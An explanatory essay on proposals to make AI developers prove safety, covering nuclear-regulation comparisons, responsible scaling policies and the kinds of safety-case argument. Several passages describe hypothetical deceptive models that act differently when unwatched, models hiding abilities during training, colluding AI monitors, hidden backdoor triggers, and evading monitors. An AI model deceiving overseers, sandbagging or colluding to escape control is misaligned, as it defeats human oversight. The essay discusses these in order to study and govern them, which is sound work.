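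A yearly risk limit for each model still does not cap the total risk across models. *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty*, a later plan, would let a lab develop a more general AI if the lab could show a regulator that the model's risk of loss of control was less than, say, 0.002 percent a year, or 1 in 50,000. With fifty such models in use at once, the total risk could reach about 1 in 1,000 a year.

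### The nuclear comparison

Both papers on affirmative safety cite the safety goals of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) as a precedent. Miotti and Wasil wrote that anyone who wants to develop a reactor must show that it has less than a 0.1 percent chance of increasing cancer risks for people living nearby. The actual goal, according to the NRC's *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*, is that the risk of fatal cancer from a plant should not exceed 0.1 percent of the risk of fatal cancer from all other causes.

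The 0.1 percent is therefore a limit on the size of the added risk, and Miotti and Wasil mistook it for the chance of any added risk. Suppose cancer from other causes kills 200 of every 100,000 people near a plant each year. Under the goal, the plant should add no more than 0.2 deaths to that number. A plant that was certain to add 0.1 deaths would meet the goal but fail the test that Miotti and Wasil described.

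Wasil and colleagues partly corrected this in the 2024 paper. The main text still gives a figure of 0.1 percent, this time for deaths from reactor accidents, without saying what it is a percentage of, but they explain in a footnote that it means 0.1 percent of certain other risks Americans face.

A second problem is that both papers present the goals as something a company must prove. The Commission wrote in its final policy statement of 1986 that it did not intend them to be the sole basis for licensing decisions, and NRC staff describe the statement in one paper as "not a regulation". In 1987, the Commission's advisory committee on reactor safety recommended that staff use the goals to judge whether the regulations were adequate, and not to make decisions about specific plants. Reactor companies do carry a burden of proof, because they have to comply with detailed rules to get a licence.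 But the goals are weak evidence that a regulator can require a company to prove that its risk of disaster is below a given number.

Wasil and colleagues also wrote that reactor designs must show an expected frequency of core damage below 1 in 10,000 years. The Commission's provisional 1983 policy included a similar objective for large-scale core melts, which it said "should normally" be met. The Commission dropped the objective from its 1986 statement, although its advisers recommended the same figure again in 1987.

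The comparison is also less useful for deliberate harm. According to the NRC, the 1983 goals excluded sabotage and the theft of nuclear material because there was "no basis for measuring risk in these cases". Much of the danger from AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks comes from people who intend to cause harm. To prove that such a risk was below 1 in 100,000, a developer would have to estimate a kind of risk that nuclear regulators had chosen not to estimate.

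The example limits for AI look lenient if another nuclear safety goal is applied correctly. Under that goal, an average person living within a mile of a plant should face a risk of prompt death from a reactor accident no greater than 0.1 percent of the risk from all other accidents. If a person's yearly risk of dying in an accident is 1 in 2,000, the nuclear limit is 1 in 2 million a year. If a loss of control over AI killed everyone, a limit of 1 in 100,000 a year for the whole industry would expose each person on Earth to twenty times that risk. If the same limit applied separately to each of fifty releases a year, each person's risk of death from AI would be about as high as from all other accidents combined. Wasil and colleagues' category also includes lesser catastrophes, so the real difference could be smaller.

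The history of the goals also suggests that setting good limits might take many years. A British nuclear official, F. R. Farmer, proposed a numerical safety criterion for reactors in 1967. The first method for calculating the overall risk of the common type of American reactor appeared in 1975, and the Commission adopted its final goals in 1986. Before then, its advisers had proposed giving extra weight to rare accidents that kill many people at once. A regulator could do the same for AI by setting a stricter limit for extinction than for a cyberattack.

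### Three kinds of technical evidence

Wasil and colleagues suggested technical evidence about how a model behaves, what happens inside it, and how the developer made it. These kinds of evidence can overlap.

Behavioural evidence becomes stronger as testers use more prompts, make them more varied and representative, and deliberately try to provoke dangerous answers. The example is a "sandwiching" experiment, named for a model whose ability lies between a novice's and an expert's. If the task is to give medical advice, the developer trains the model on ratings of its answers by people without medical training. A doctor then checks whether the model has learned to give correct answers or only ones that laypeople find convincing. If they are only convincing, the training method has not prevented deception.

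The experiment works only if someone knows more than the model. When a model surpasses every expert, researchers need a substitute. OpenAI used a much weaker model, about the size of GPT-2, to supervise the training of GPT-4 and test whether a weak supervisor could teach a stronger system to answer honestly. The weak model represented a human supervising a system more intelligent than any person. Such experiments can show that a training method works under these conditions, but a developer would still need evidence that the method had worked on its own model.

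For evidence about a model's internals, Wasil and colleagues proposed a test using two models that give identical outputs on a chosen set of prompts. One follows the developer's instructions. The other follows them when it detects monitoring but ignores them when it infers that it is not being watched. The developer has to identify the second model from the internals of both. A harder version would use a hundred models, an unknown number of them deceptive, and testers would repeat it in many settings. The models that Hubinger and colleagues had trained to insert security flaws in 2024 would be suitable subjects. However, a method that detects deliberately trained deception might miss deception that arises by accident.

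Developers could also offer formal arguments about a model's internals. They would choose a statement whose truth would be evidence of safety, such as that the model reports its beliefs accurately, and then prove it. A computer can check the proof even if it is too complicated for the developer to understand. In 2024, researchers working on formal proofs about AI models mostly studied the much smaller problem of showing that slightly altering a model's input would not change its output. That is useful against some attacks, but the unchanged output could still be harmful.

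Evidence about development would come from systems that are safe by design. Engineers might prove that a training process always produces models with a certain property, that the hardware meets security requirements, or that code written by an AI does only what its specification permits. In a hypothetical example, researchers discover a new way of building powerful AI that comes with mathematical guarantees. It might cost more than current methods, so governments might have to require companies to use it for any model above a certain level of capability.

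Some of this third kind of evidence could exist before training starts, and it might also be easier to obtain. In the comments on Wasil's 2023 post, one reader cited an argument that checking a finished model for deception means competing with a capable adversary that is trying to hide, while preventing deception during training may not. Wasil agreed that arguments about the training process would be relevant and wanted regulators to be flexible about the evidence they accepted.

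The paper does not explain how a regulator would turn any of this evidence into a probability such as 1 in 100,000. A doctor's verdict on a sandwiching experiment, for example, does not measure how likely someone is to use the model to make a biological weapon.

### Evidence about the company

A developer would also have to show that it was fit to handle a dangerous model. *Affirmative safety* gives examples of this operational evidence. A company might have to prove that its model would be hard to steal, since theft would make its other safeguards useless. It might have to do well in an independent assessment of its safety culture, like the International Atomic Energy Agency's assessments of nuclear plants, in which visiting experts observe work, interview staff and review past decisions. It might also need an emergency plan to warn government officials about a sudden danger and to stop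 an experiment or withdraw a model.

Wasil and colleagues contrasted their approach with the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The framework covers all kinds of AI, including small systems with little effect on the public, and does not specify how much risk is acceptable. It does recommend that development and deployment stop safely when a system presents unacceptable risks, including catastrophic ones, until people can manage them. Wasil and colleagues strongly agreed, but wanted a regulator to examine the evidence and decide whether a company had reached that point, whereas the NIST framework leaves that decision to the company.

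### Later uses of the term

The terms "burden of proof" and "safety case" stayed in use alongside "affirmative safety". In autumn 2023, *Voluntary commitments insufficient to end race to godlike AI* (Wasil, 2023) made much the same demand without using the new phrase. It described an agency that could prohibit frontier systems unless companies had shown that the systems were "sufficiently safe". Krueger's other co-authors on the *Science* paper asked for safety cases. By 2025, some definitions of "safety case" had come to include limits set by a regulator. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025), a review of treaty proposals, quotes the *International AI Safety Report* as describing a safety case in which the developer shows that its product "does not exceed maximum risk thresholds set by the regulator".

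Anthropic uses similar language. Its plans for a future class of more dangerous models include "affirmative cases", according to the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI). In a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic expected to need "a strong affirmative case" about the risk of models pursuing goals their makers did not intend, once a model could do the work of the company's most junior researchers or dramatically speed up AI progress.

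*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, which Murphy wrote with four colleagues at Berkeley, is the clearest successor to the 2024 paper. It recommends that companies, governments and others set risk thresholds together, and that an "affirmative safety approach" give developers an incentive to comply. Like the 2024 paper, it covers discrimination and economic disruption as well as weapons.

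They were more cautious about numbers, however. They warned that estimates for rare or new kinds of disaster rest on debatable assumptions and may produce a very broad range instead of a clear line. They therefore recommended a margin of safety. For example, if the limit is 1 in 100,000 and three experts estimate a model's risk at 1 in 10 million, 1 in a million and 1 in 10,000, the middle estimate is well within the limit, but the average, about 1 in 30,000, exceeds it. A regulator that wanted a margin of safety might use the highest estimate, which is ten times the limit, and the developer would then have to produce better evidence or add safeguards.

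## Where did companies' own safety policies leave the burden of proof?

Anthropic had already published its responsible scaling policy, in September 2023, when Miotti and Wasil asked governments to make developers prove safety. The policy required stronger safeguards as the company's models became more capable, and other companies soon published similar policies. Critics and defenders argued that autumn over whether such policies put the burden of proof on the company or on people who feared its models. Anthropic's policy put little of the burden on the company while a model appeared weak and more once it appeared dangerous, but the company judged its own evidence at every stage.

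### How a responsible scaling policy worked

The idea came largely from ARC Evals (later renamed METR), the team that had examined GPT-4 before its release. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) asks a developer to specify what level of capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when going further would be too dangerous. The developer lists the capabilities it will test for and the protections each would require. If testing reveals one of these capabilities before the required protections are ready, the developer pauses.

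METR gave the example of a model that could help someone build a biological weapon. Its developer would have to prevent users from getting that help and stop thieves from copying the model. The developer should not deploy the model, even to its own staff, if it couldn't prevent this misuse. If it couldn't prevent theft, it should not build any more models with that ability until its security improved.

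Anthropic (2023) turned this into a scale of AI Safety Levels, loosely based on the biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous germs. It placed Claude 2, its model at the time, at level 2, which covers models that show early signs of dangerous abilities but are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. A level 3 model would substantially increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, or show early signs of being able to copy itself and survive without human help.

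To test for self-copying, Anthropic drafted five sample tasks that would each take a human expert two to eight hours. In one, the model had to write a worm that would spread through poorly protected computers. In another, it had to retrain a publicly available model to insult anyone who asked about its birthday. A model passed a task if it succeeded once in ten tries, and passing at least half the tasks would trigger the next level.

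Anthropic planned to run its tests every three months and after every fourfold increase in effective compute, which is computing power adjusted for better training methods. It aimed for tests that would trigger before a model became dangerous, with a sixfold margin in effective compute. Suppose a model would first trigger the tests at 10 units and become dangerous at 60. If the company tests at 9 units and finds nothing, its next test, at 36, still comes in time. But if the real margin is only threefold, the model becomes dangerous at 30 units, before that next test.

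Anthropic promised to stop training and investigate if a test triggered before the safeguards were ready. It could restart if it confirmed that the test had been too cautious and wrote a better one. If the model was close to the next level, training would stay paused until the company had defined that level and put the level's security measures in place. If the model had already passed that level, the company would lock down access to the model and consider deleting it.

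### The charge that models were presumed safe

Miotti and Wasil made five objections to these policies. The table sets them beside what Anthropic had written.

| Objection | Anthropic's first policy |
|---|---|
| A model is presumed safe until auditors show that it is dangerous | Training continues unless a test finds warning signs, but the tests should trigger before the model is dangerous |
| Companies oversee themselves and can break their rules if they fear a competitor | The board approves changes, and could loosen the limits in an "extreme emergency" |
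| Safeguards for the most dangerous systems do not exist | The company does not yet know the right safeguards for level 4 |
| Companies need not specify what they will do after finding a danger | The company will pause training and follow set steps |
| The tests are inadequate because nobody has a complete list of dangers | The company does not expect its tests to be comprehensive |

The fourth objection was wrong about Anthropic, because its response to a triggered test was fairly detailed. Anthropic had conceded most of the third and fifth objections. It also wrote that nobody could yet establish an upper limit on what a model could do.

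On the second objection, METR's proposal was more permissive than Anthropic's policy. METR suggested that a developer could continue if its rivals' work posed unacceptable risks and it had tried everything else, including lobbying hard for regulation. It would have to tell its staff, its board and the authorities that its work was no longer safe. Anthropic's policy made an exception for cases such as a rogue state being about to cause a global catastrophe, and the company would have to consult governments first.

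The first objection matters most for the burden of proof, and it is only partly right. Anthropic's rule required the company to run the tests itself and stop if it found a warning sign. But it could continue as long as it found none, and the tests could easily miss one.

For example, suppose a model has a 10 percent chance of succeeding on each try at each of the five tasks. Anthropic thought that developers could probably make such a model succeed far more often without much difficulty, so the tests ought to catch it. If the tries are independent, the model has about a 65 percent chance of passing each task and a 77 percent chance of passing at least three of the five. That leaves a 23 percent chance that the tests miss it and training continues.

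The burden became heavier at higher levels. After a test triggered, the company could not resume until it confirmed that the model was not close to the next level, so doubt counted against the company. Before it could deploy a level 3 model, leading experts had to try and fail to get help from the model that could lead to catastrophe, with its safeguards on. Such a result is only an absence of evidence of danger, but the company had to produce it.

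For level 4, Anthropic sketched something close to affirmative safety. It expected to need an "affirmative case" that its models would not undermine its safety measures or cause a large-scale catastrophe on their own. It also wrote that affirmative evidence of a model's safety was generally impossible to give in 2023. Anthropic had therefore accepted the full burden of proof only in a section it called early thoughts, for models that did not yet exist.

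### The missing limit on risk

Simeon Campos, who worked on AI standards in European and international bodies, published *Responsible Scaling Policies Are Risk Management Done Wrong* in late October 2023. He argued that risk management means showing that risks are below an acceptable level, so a company has failed at it if it doesn't know how dangerous its system is. He rejected the view that people who claim AI is dangerous should have to prove it.

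Campos compared METR's proposal with ISO 31000, a general standard for managing risk in any organisation. Under ISO 31000, an organisation first specifies how much risk it may take. METR began with capabilities instead, and neither METR nor Anthropic said what probability of disaster would be too high. Suppose a company's rule is that a model must not enable most people with a life sciences degree to make a biological weapon. Campos asked whether it would be acceptable for a model to enable a tenth of them, a question nobody can answer without a limit on the risk itself.

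Campos made a similar point about theft. At level 3, Anthropic aimed to make stealing its models expensive for a hostile state, but not to prevent it. He thought this left a significant chance that Russia or China would steal one, and the policy contained no estimate of the resulting harm. He asked forecasters and AI safety researchers he knew, and some put the yearly chance of human extinction from a level 3 system at up to 5 percent. Such an informal poll is weak evidence about the real risk, but it shows that informed people could read the policy and conclude that it permitted an enormous risk.

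Campos also objected to what he called the "white knight clause", which lets a company continue because its rivals are worse. He argued that every AI company believes it is one of the good ones. He wanted to rename the policies "Voluntary Safety Commitments" and have independent experts publish estimates of the risk from level 3 systems.

His criticism is strongest where he asks for a stated limit. But limits alone would not have settled much, because in 2023 nobody had a reliable way to estimate the probabilities. A company could have promised to keep the chance of disaster below 1 in 100,000 and then judged for itself that it was doing so.

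### The defence

Evan Hubinger of Anthropic, who had helped draft its policy, had already defended such policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). He argued that anyone who wants a pause must have some idea of what would end it, and that a scaling policy states this condition. In his view, developers could rely on tests showing that models were incapable of taking over while the models were weak. For later models, developers should admit in their policies that nobody yet knew what would demonstrate safety.

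Hubinger hoped that researchers would fill this gap by learning to understand a model's internals well enough to rule out deception. Under his plan, the burden of proof would eventually rest on the developer, which would have to stop scaling up if it could not show such understanding. Governments would make the policies compulsory, which he thought would be easier once most companies had adopted them voluntarily.

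One commenter on Hubinger's post disliked the assumption that a pause would be temporary. A company that pauses until it believes its model is safe faces the same competitive pressure to resume that made it hurry before. The commenter wanted developers to show outside organisations that scaling was safe before doing it, and accepted that this might never be possible.

Paul Christiano, whom METR credited with much of the thinking behind its proposal, agreed with the critics on several points in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* (2023). He wrote that voluntary policies were no substitute for regulation and that the public should demand more safety than companies would offer. Anthropic could change its policy just by getting its board's approval and publishing the changes, and he would have liked independent oversight of them. He thought an immediate pause would be safest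 in an ideal world, but expected good policies to be easier to achieve and to bring most of the benefit.

Christiano estimated that a very good policy, implemented well, might cut the risk tenfold. When a reader called this figure wild, he explained in the comments on another copy of *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that he was also assuming international regulation. His estimate is therefore not evidence that companies acting alone would achieve a similar reduction.

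He also expected the policies to make regulation easier by giving legislators working examples and making strict precautions seem normal. This prediction was fairly accurate. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks later served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union. After readers complained, METR had added to its own proposal that it did not intend the policies to replace regulation "now or in the future".

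Neither side thought the full burden of proof would be easy to meet. In a dialogue from the same month, *What's up with "Responsible Scaling Policies"?* (2023), one participant thought developers probably couldn't make a good affirmative case from a model's internals within five years. Requiring one would therefore come close to a ban, which gives anyone who doesn't want a ban a reason to begin with tests.

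The other participant worried about the unwritten parts of Anthropic's policy. The company had promised to define its level 4 tests before it trained a level 3 model. This participant called the promise an "IOU" for the most important decisions and feared that people might stop criticising Anthropic because of a commitment it never kept. The two roughly agreed on a 60 percent chance that the company would specify level 4 in detail within two years if no model had reached level 3 by then.

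### From a temporary bridge to the Seoul commitments

The scientists who wanted to put the burden of proof on developers also saw a use for these policies. Bengio and colleagues wanted companies to make detailed if-then commitments, open to independent scrutiny, as a stopgap until regulation was complete. The Venice group later wanted to build its own framework on companies' existing commitments. Both groups wanted governments to take over from companies in judging whether AI systems were safe.

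In May 2024, governments at the AI summit in Seoul announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Sixteen companies signed at first, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI. Each promised to publish a safety framework with thresholds at which a model's severe risks would be intolerable unless the company reduced them. Each also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risks below those thresholds.

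As written, these commitments were closer to affirmative safety than Anthropic's first policy was. A company could go ahead only if it assessed that the remaining risk was below the threshold, so failing to find a danger was not obviously enough. But each company set its own thresholds, with advice from governments where appropriate, and made the assessment itself. The commitments were voluntary, and no regulator had to agree that a company had met them.

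One commenter on *Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Long-Term Benefit* thought that Anthropic's policy had probably done a lot to bring about the Seoul commitments and similar policies at other companies, but considered its presentation misleading because it did not strictly require the company to pause. The policy does explicitly commit Anthropic to pausing if the required safeguards are not ready, but Anthropic could rewrite the safeguards, the tests or the commitment itself with its board's approval.

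### Anthropic drops the promise to pause alone

In version 2.2 of its policy, from May 2025, Anthropic still promised not to train or deploy a model capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable. It began using its level 3 safeguards the same month. In February 2026 it published version 3.0, which dropped the promise to pause regardless of what other companies did. Anthropic had once described that promise as perhaps the policy's most notable aspect in *Responsible Capability Scaling*.

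One of the three reasons Anthropic (2026) gave for the change was that its tests did not give clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but it also could not show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies ended.

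Anthropic had added the safeguards even though the evidence was inconclusive. It had also hoped that reaching a threshold would persuade governments and other companies to act, but they were not persuaded by inconclusive evidence. A company that accepts the burden of proof for its own models therefore still has to prove that there is a danger to get others to act.

The company's second reason was that governments had come to care more about competition and economic growth, and the US federal government had made little progress on safety. Its third was that a single company might be unable to provide some safeguards for more capable models. For example, a developer would probably need help from national security agencies to protect a model against the most capable state hackers. Anthropic described its higher safety levels as still largely undefined, so it had yet to fulfill most of the "IOU"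 from 2023.

Anthropic also argued in the new policy that if one developer paused while others with weaker protections went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the world might become less safe. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, an executive gave TIME a similar explanation, and the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns about slowing down alone.

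Campos had warned about this reasoning. It may be correct for a single company, since one developer's pause does little good if its rivals quickly take its place. But every developer can use the same argument, and if they all do, nobody stops. Anthropic recognised this as a collective action problem and responded by separating what it planned to do itself from what it thought the whole industry should do.

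| Capability | Anthropic's own plan | What every frontier developer should argue convincingly |
|---|---|---|
| Helping people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons | Keep protections at least as strong as those of level 3 | Individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
| Sabotage by AI systems with access to sensitive work | Report on the systems' abilities, their behaviour and how the company monitors them | The systems will not carry out sabotage that makes a later catastrophe much more likely |
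| Automating the work of large research teams | Pursue ambitious security research, log all critical AI development and get an outside review | Neither state-backed users nor the company's own staff could use the models to cause a catastrophe, and the models are unlikely to cause one themselves |

The right-hand column is much closer to affirmative safety than anything in the 2023 policy. Anthropic thought third parties should ideally decide which developers had to make these arguments and whether the arguments were good enough. It declined to bind itself unilaterally to the standard, but promised to stay in line with the recommendations if it could be confident that other relevant developers were doing so.

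The company replaced some of its fixed commitments with public goals and promised a report on its models' risks every three to six months. In these reports, it would describe any gaps between its safeguards and its recommendations to the industry, and explain whether it believed the benefits of its models justified the risks. Under this test, a large enough benefit could justify a risk that a fixed limit would rule out.

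In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Zvi reported that many outsiders who followed Anthropic closely concluded that it had broken its commitments. Anthropic could fairly answer that it had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but a promise that the company can revise gives little security. By the end of May 2026, Anthropic had revised the policy three more times.

### Other companies and outside evaluators

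OpenAI's Preparedness Framework and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also tie safeguards to capabilities. In its April 2025 version, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Google DeepMind's September 2025 version calls for a safety case review before the company releases a model that has reached certain dangerous capabilities, but the company itself decides whether the safety case succeeds.

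In autumn 2026, two companies gave outsiders a closer view of their evidence. In October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to an employee's, and compared them to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Anthropic could require narrow redactions in their reports but could not veto them. In November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four organisations would publish independently within an agreed scope, although OpenAI could remove confidential information and ask for delays.

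Embedded evaluators address one of the main objections to trusting developers' evidence by making it harder for a company to report only its favourable tests. But they differ from bank examiners, who work for a government that can order a bank to change what it is doing. If METR publishes a critical report, the company can still release the model.

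## How strong a proof was demanded, and could a developer supply it?

Companies that wrote their own safety policies also decided how much evidence was enough. People who wanted outsiders to decide differed widely on how strong the proof should be.

| Text | What the developer must show | When | Who judges | Standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future of Life Institute letter, March 2023 | The system follows shared safety protocols | Before development | Outside experts, with no named decision-maker | Protocols must make systems safe beyond a reasonable doubt |
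| Miotti and Wasil, October 2023 | The extinction risk is acceptably low | Before building and before public release | A national or international regulator | The regulator is convinced |
| Ditchley statement, October 2023 | The system will not cross red lines | During training for the most advanced models, and before deployment | Regulators | Their satisfaction |
| Beijing statement, March 2024 | The system will not cross red lines | Not specified | Not specified | A convincing demonstration, such as rigorous tests, a quantitative guarantee or a mathematical proof |
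| *Affirmative safety*, April 2024 | The company's practices keep each listed risk below a limit | Before development or deployment | Regulators | Numerical limits, such as 1 in 100,000 |
| Bengio and colleagues in *Science*, May 2024 | The company's plans keep risks acceptable | Not specified | Governments, with experts and outside auditors | Limits that governments set |
| IDAIS, Venice, September 2024 | The system will not cross red lines | Before deployment, and perhaps before further training | National authorities, perhaps with independent experts | A quantitative analysis that would convince the scientific community |

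### Which differences matter in practice

It matters somewhat whether a judge must be satisfied, convinced or sure beyond a reasonable doubt, but how much risk the judge will accept usually matters more.

Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, gave the example of a self-driving car that covers a million miles without a test driver having to step in, and concluded that its failure rate is probably below one in a million miles. But a car that fails once per million miles on average still has a 37 percent chance of covering that distance without a failure. To rule out a higher failure rate with 50 percent confidence, roughly the civil standard of proof, the car must cover about 0.7 million miles without failing. For 95 percent confidence it needs 3 million miles, and for 99 percent, something like the criminal standard, it needs 4.6 million, which is less than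 seven times the distance needed for 50 percent.

If the regulator instead lowers the permitted failure rate tenfold, each of these distances grows tenfold. The example limits for AI range from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10 million, although they cover different harms and periods. A standard such as "beyond a reasonable doubt" therefore omits the more important number if it doesn't specify a permitted failure rate.

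A record without disasters could never prove that a system meets the strictest limits. To show with 95 percent confidence that the chance of a disaster is below 1 in 10 million a year, a developer would need about 30 million years without one. The developer therefore has to give reasons why a disaster is unlikely, and whoever judges the proof has to assess them.

The proposals also differ on whether a developer can use its safeguards as evidence of safety. Some of the Beijing red lines concern what a model can do, such as carry out serious cyberattacks by itself. A filter would not help a developer meet these, because the model would still have the ability. Under the proposal in *Science*, the developer could point to filters, monitoring and restrictions on who may use the model. By 2026, frontier models could find and exploit flaws in every major operating system, so this difference could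 decide whether a company was allowed to release a new model.

A regulator judging the proof may hear only the developer's side. In *Safety Cases*, Clymer and three co-authors recommended that outside experts write a "risk case" against the system, and that the regulator read it alongside the developer's safety case. They compared this to putting the AI system on trial. The idea came from Charles Haddon-Cave's inquiry into the crash of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. He had proposed replacing safety cases with risk cases so that people would concentrate on what could go wrong. Under the paper's proposal, the developer would still carry the burden of proof, but outside experts would look for gaps in its argument.

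### Is the demand a ban in disguise?

Nobody can prove that a general-purpose system will never do harm, because people can give it any instruction and testers can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, yet Dalrymple and colleagues noted that users found ways around its safety measures within a day of its release. They also cited research showing that someone could hide a trigger in a model and that, for cryptographic reasons, the trigger would be very hard to find without already knowing it. A law requiring proof of safety would therefore ban every general-purpose system while appearing to offer companies a route to approval.

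This objection works against a demand for certainty, but most of the texts call only for bounded risk. Buhl and colleagues wrote that evidence rarely proves a safety claim with certainty, but gives reasons to believe it that later evidence may override. Regulators in other industries often divide risks into three zones. They forbid the highest risks, accept the lowest without further work, and require companies to take every reasonable measure to reduce those in between. A regulator can also compare a system with what it would replace, for example by requiring a self-driving car to be at least as safe as a human driver.

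Bounding the risk of a highly capable model is still very hard. Miotti and Wasil admitted that experts did not know how to show affirmative safety, and concluded that companies might have to find new kinds of evidence before they could build sufficiently dangerous systems. A year later, Buhl and colleagues thought that developers could already make reasonable arguments about current models, but that nobody knew how to reliably assure the safety of models with much more dangerous capabilities. They thought companies should not deploy such models until somebody did.

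For those models, the rule is a ban until the science improves, as these authors openly say. Their opponents can reasonably argue that the benefits of powerful AI are worth more risk, but that argument is about how much risk to allow.

The charge of disguise is stronger against the Venice statement. The signatories described a quantitative safety case as common practice in other safety-critical engineering, even though they thought the science needed to control advanced AI did not yet exist. A legislator who read only that description might think companies could meet the requirement with known methods.

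The problem comes largely from building systems that can do almost anything. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) describes an alternative in which developers build AI that surpasses people in one carefully chosen field, such as predicting the shapes of proteins, and has little knowledge of hacking or persuasion. A developer could then have strong assurance that the system cannot escape human control on its own. That assurance weakens if several narrow systems with different skills pursue their own survival and work together, or if one builds a more capable version of itself.

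### The argument that a model is too weak

*Safety Cases*, from March 2024, gave the most detailed early answer to what a developer could show. It sorted the possible arguments into four kinds and explained them with a robber and a diamond. The diamond may be safe because the robber is an infant (inability), is in jail (control) or does not steal (trustworthiness), or because the head of a security company vouches for the diamond's safety (deference).

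In an inability argument, the developer claims that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it were free of all restrictions. Suppose the fear is that a model will earn money online and keep copying itself until it has substantial resources. The developer would have to establish six things:

1. A red team, a group that plays the attacker, has listed the ways in which users or the model itself could bring about this outcome.
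2. The team has designed proxy tasks, which are safer tasks that any model capable of carrying out those plans should be able to do. One might be to open an account by itself on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid jobs.
3. The model fails the proxy tasks even after the developer has trained it on examples of people doing them.
4. This extra training reliably brings out abilities that the model has.
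5. The model will not gain the missing abilities while it is in use.
6. The red team is good enough at finding dangerous plans compared with real attackers and the model itself.

The extra training addresses a common objection to capability tests, that the testers may have asked in the wrong way. If a model cannot do a task even after seeing many worked examples, bad instructions are a less likely explanation. But the fourth claim is fragile, because the examples may be too few or too similar, or the model may be able to do the task by a method that none of them shows. A very advanced model might also resist the training to hide its abilities. Clymer and colleagues wrote that the assumptions behind this technique were not well understood.

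The fifth claim can fail after release. A model that keeps learning might have hundreds of conversations with biology professors and pick up missing steps in making a weapon. Users may also write better software around the model. The sixth claim is hard to establish because no red team will think of everything.

*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) describes a test as giving only a lower bound on a model's ability, whereas an inability argument needs an upper bound.

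The developer can partly make up for this with a margin of safety, by showing that the model fails even easier versions of the dangerous task. For example, no plausible improvement in surrounding software would enable GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, to cause a catastrophe.

*Safety Cases* rates inability arguments as potentially strong enough to bring the risk below an acceptable level by themselves, and as usable without major new research. But they stop working as models improve. The paper expects that a system able to automate half of the mental work in a large economy, measured by value, could probably also copy itself across the internet at a profit. A company that builds very useful general-purpose AI would therefore lose its simplest argument for safety.

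### Arguments for stronger models

In a control argument, the developer accepts that its model may be dangerous but claims that restrictions will contain it. For example, a second AI model might monitor everything the first one does. A red team tests this defence by assuming that the first model and some of its users are trying as hard as they can to cause a catastrophe, then looking for ways past the monitor. The team has some advantages because it knows the defences and can try many attacks. But the argument fails if someone steals the model and runs it without the restrictions. It also becomes harder to make once a model produces work that people cannot easily check.

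In a trustworthiness argument, the developer claims that the model would not cause a catastrophe even if it could. Good behaviour in tests is necessary but not enough, because users will give the model far more inputs than testers did, including rare ones that make it fail. Engineers deal with rare failures by adding backups. If a model and two watchdogs each fail independently on 1 in 1,000 requests, and a catastrophe requires all three to fail at once, it could happen on only 1 request in a billion.

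But AI models often learn from similar data and may share weaknesses. If a single trick defeats all three on 1 in 100,000 requests, the risk is about ten thousand times greater than if they failed independently. The models might also be waiting for a good opportunity to misbehave together. Clymer and the others thought ruling this out for advanced AI would probably require fundamental advances.

With a deference argument, the developer relies on AI advisers that are at least as good as human experts at judging whether another system is safe. The developer must first use a trustworthiness argument to show that the advisers are honest.

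The authors rated sixteen specific arguments on how soon a developer could use them, how strong they could be and how well they would work for very powerful AI. None received full marks on all three.

### A safety case built on red lines

In October 2024, Buhl and colleagues sketched an inability argument of the kind a company could submit in a document. Their imaginary model has a trillion parameters (the numbers a model adjusts during training), and anyone with a free online account can use it. The objective is to keep the yearly chance of an event that kills at least a thousand people below 1 in 10 million. The developer argues that the model is too weak to cause such an event because it crosses none of a set of capability red lines, an idea Buhl and colleagues took from the Beijing scientists.

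The evidence would include a report on how experts chose the red lines, the results of capability tests and a report from outside red-teamers. The developer would also forecast how much users could improve the model after release, allowing for a year of improvements to prompts and surrounding software and a certain amount of further training. If the model improved by more than forecast, the developer would have to write a new safety case.

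The weak point is the step from the red lines to the number. Suppose reviewers are 99 percent sure that the argument is sound. If it is, the risk is negligible, but if the experts missed an important red line, the chance of a disaster is 1 in 10,000 a year. The overall chance is then 1 in a million a year, ten times the limit. To meet the limit, the reviewers would have to be more than 99.9 percent sure. Few could honestly be that confident when experts disagree about what the tests show.

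Buhl and colleagues did not claim that their sketch would be good enough for a real model. They expected early safety cases to use looser objectives, and advised decision-makers not to rely on these early cases until the methods improved. They also reported that there was little empirical evidence that safety cases work in other industries, although most practitioners think they do. They argued for starting anyway because companies would learn to write good safety cases only by writing some.

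### Guarantees instead of tests

Dalrymple and colleagues, who included Bengio, Russell and Tegmark, wanted to replace much of this judgement with mathematics. Above some level of risk or capability, they thought, developers should have to give evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety, and tests alone could not provide it. They called their approach "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts:

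- A world model describes mathematically how the system's actions affect its surroundings, including what is uncertain.
- A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier checks that the system meets the specification, assuming that the world model is right.

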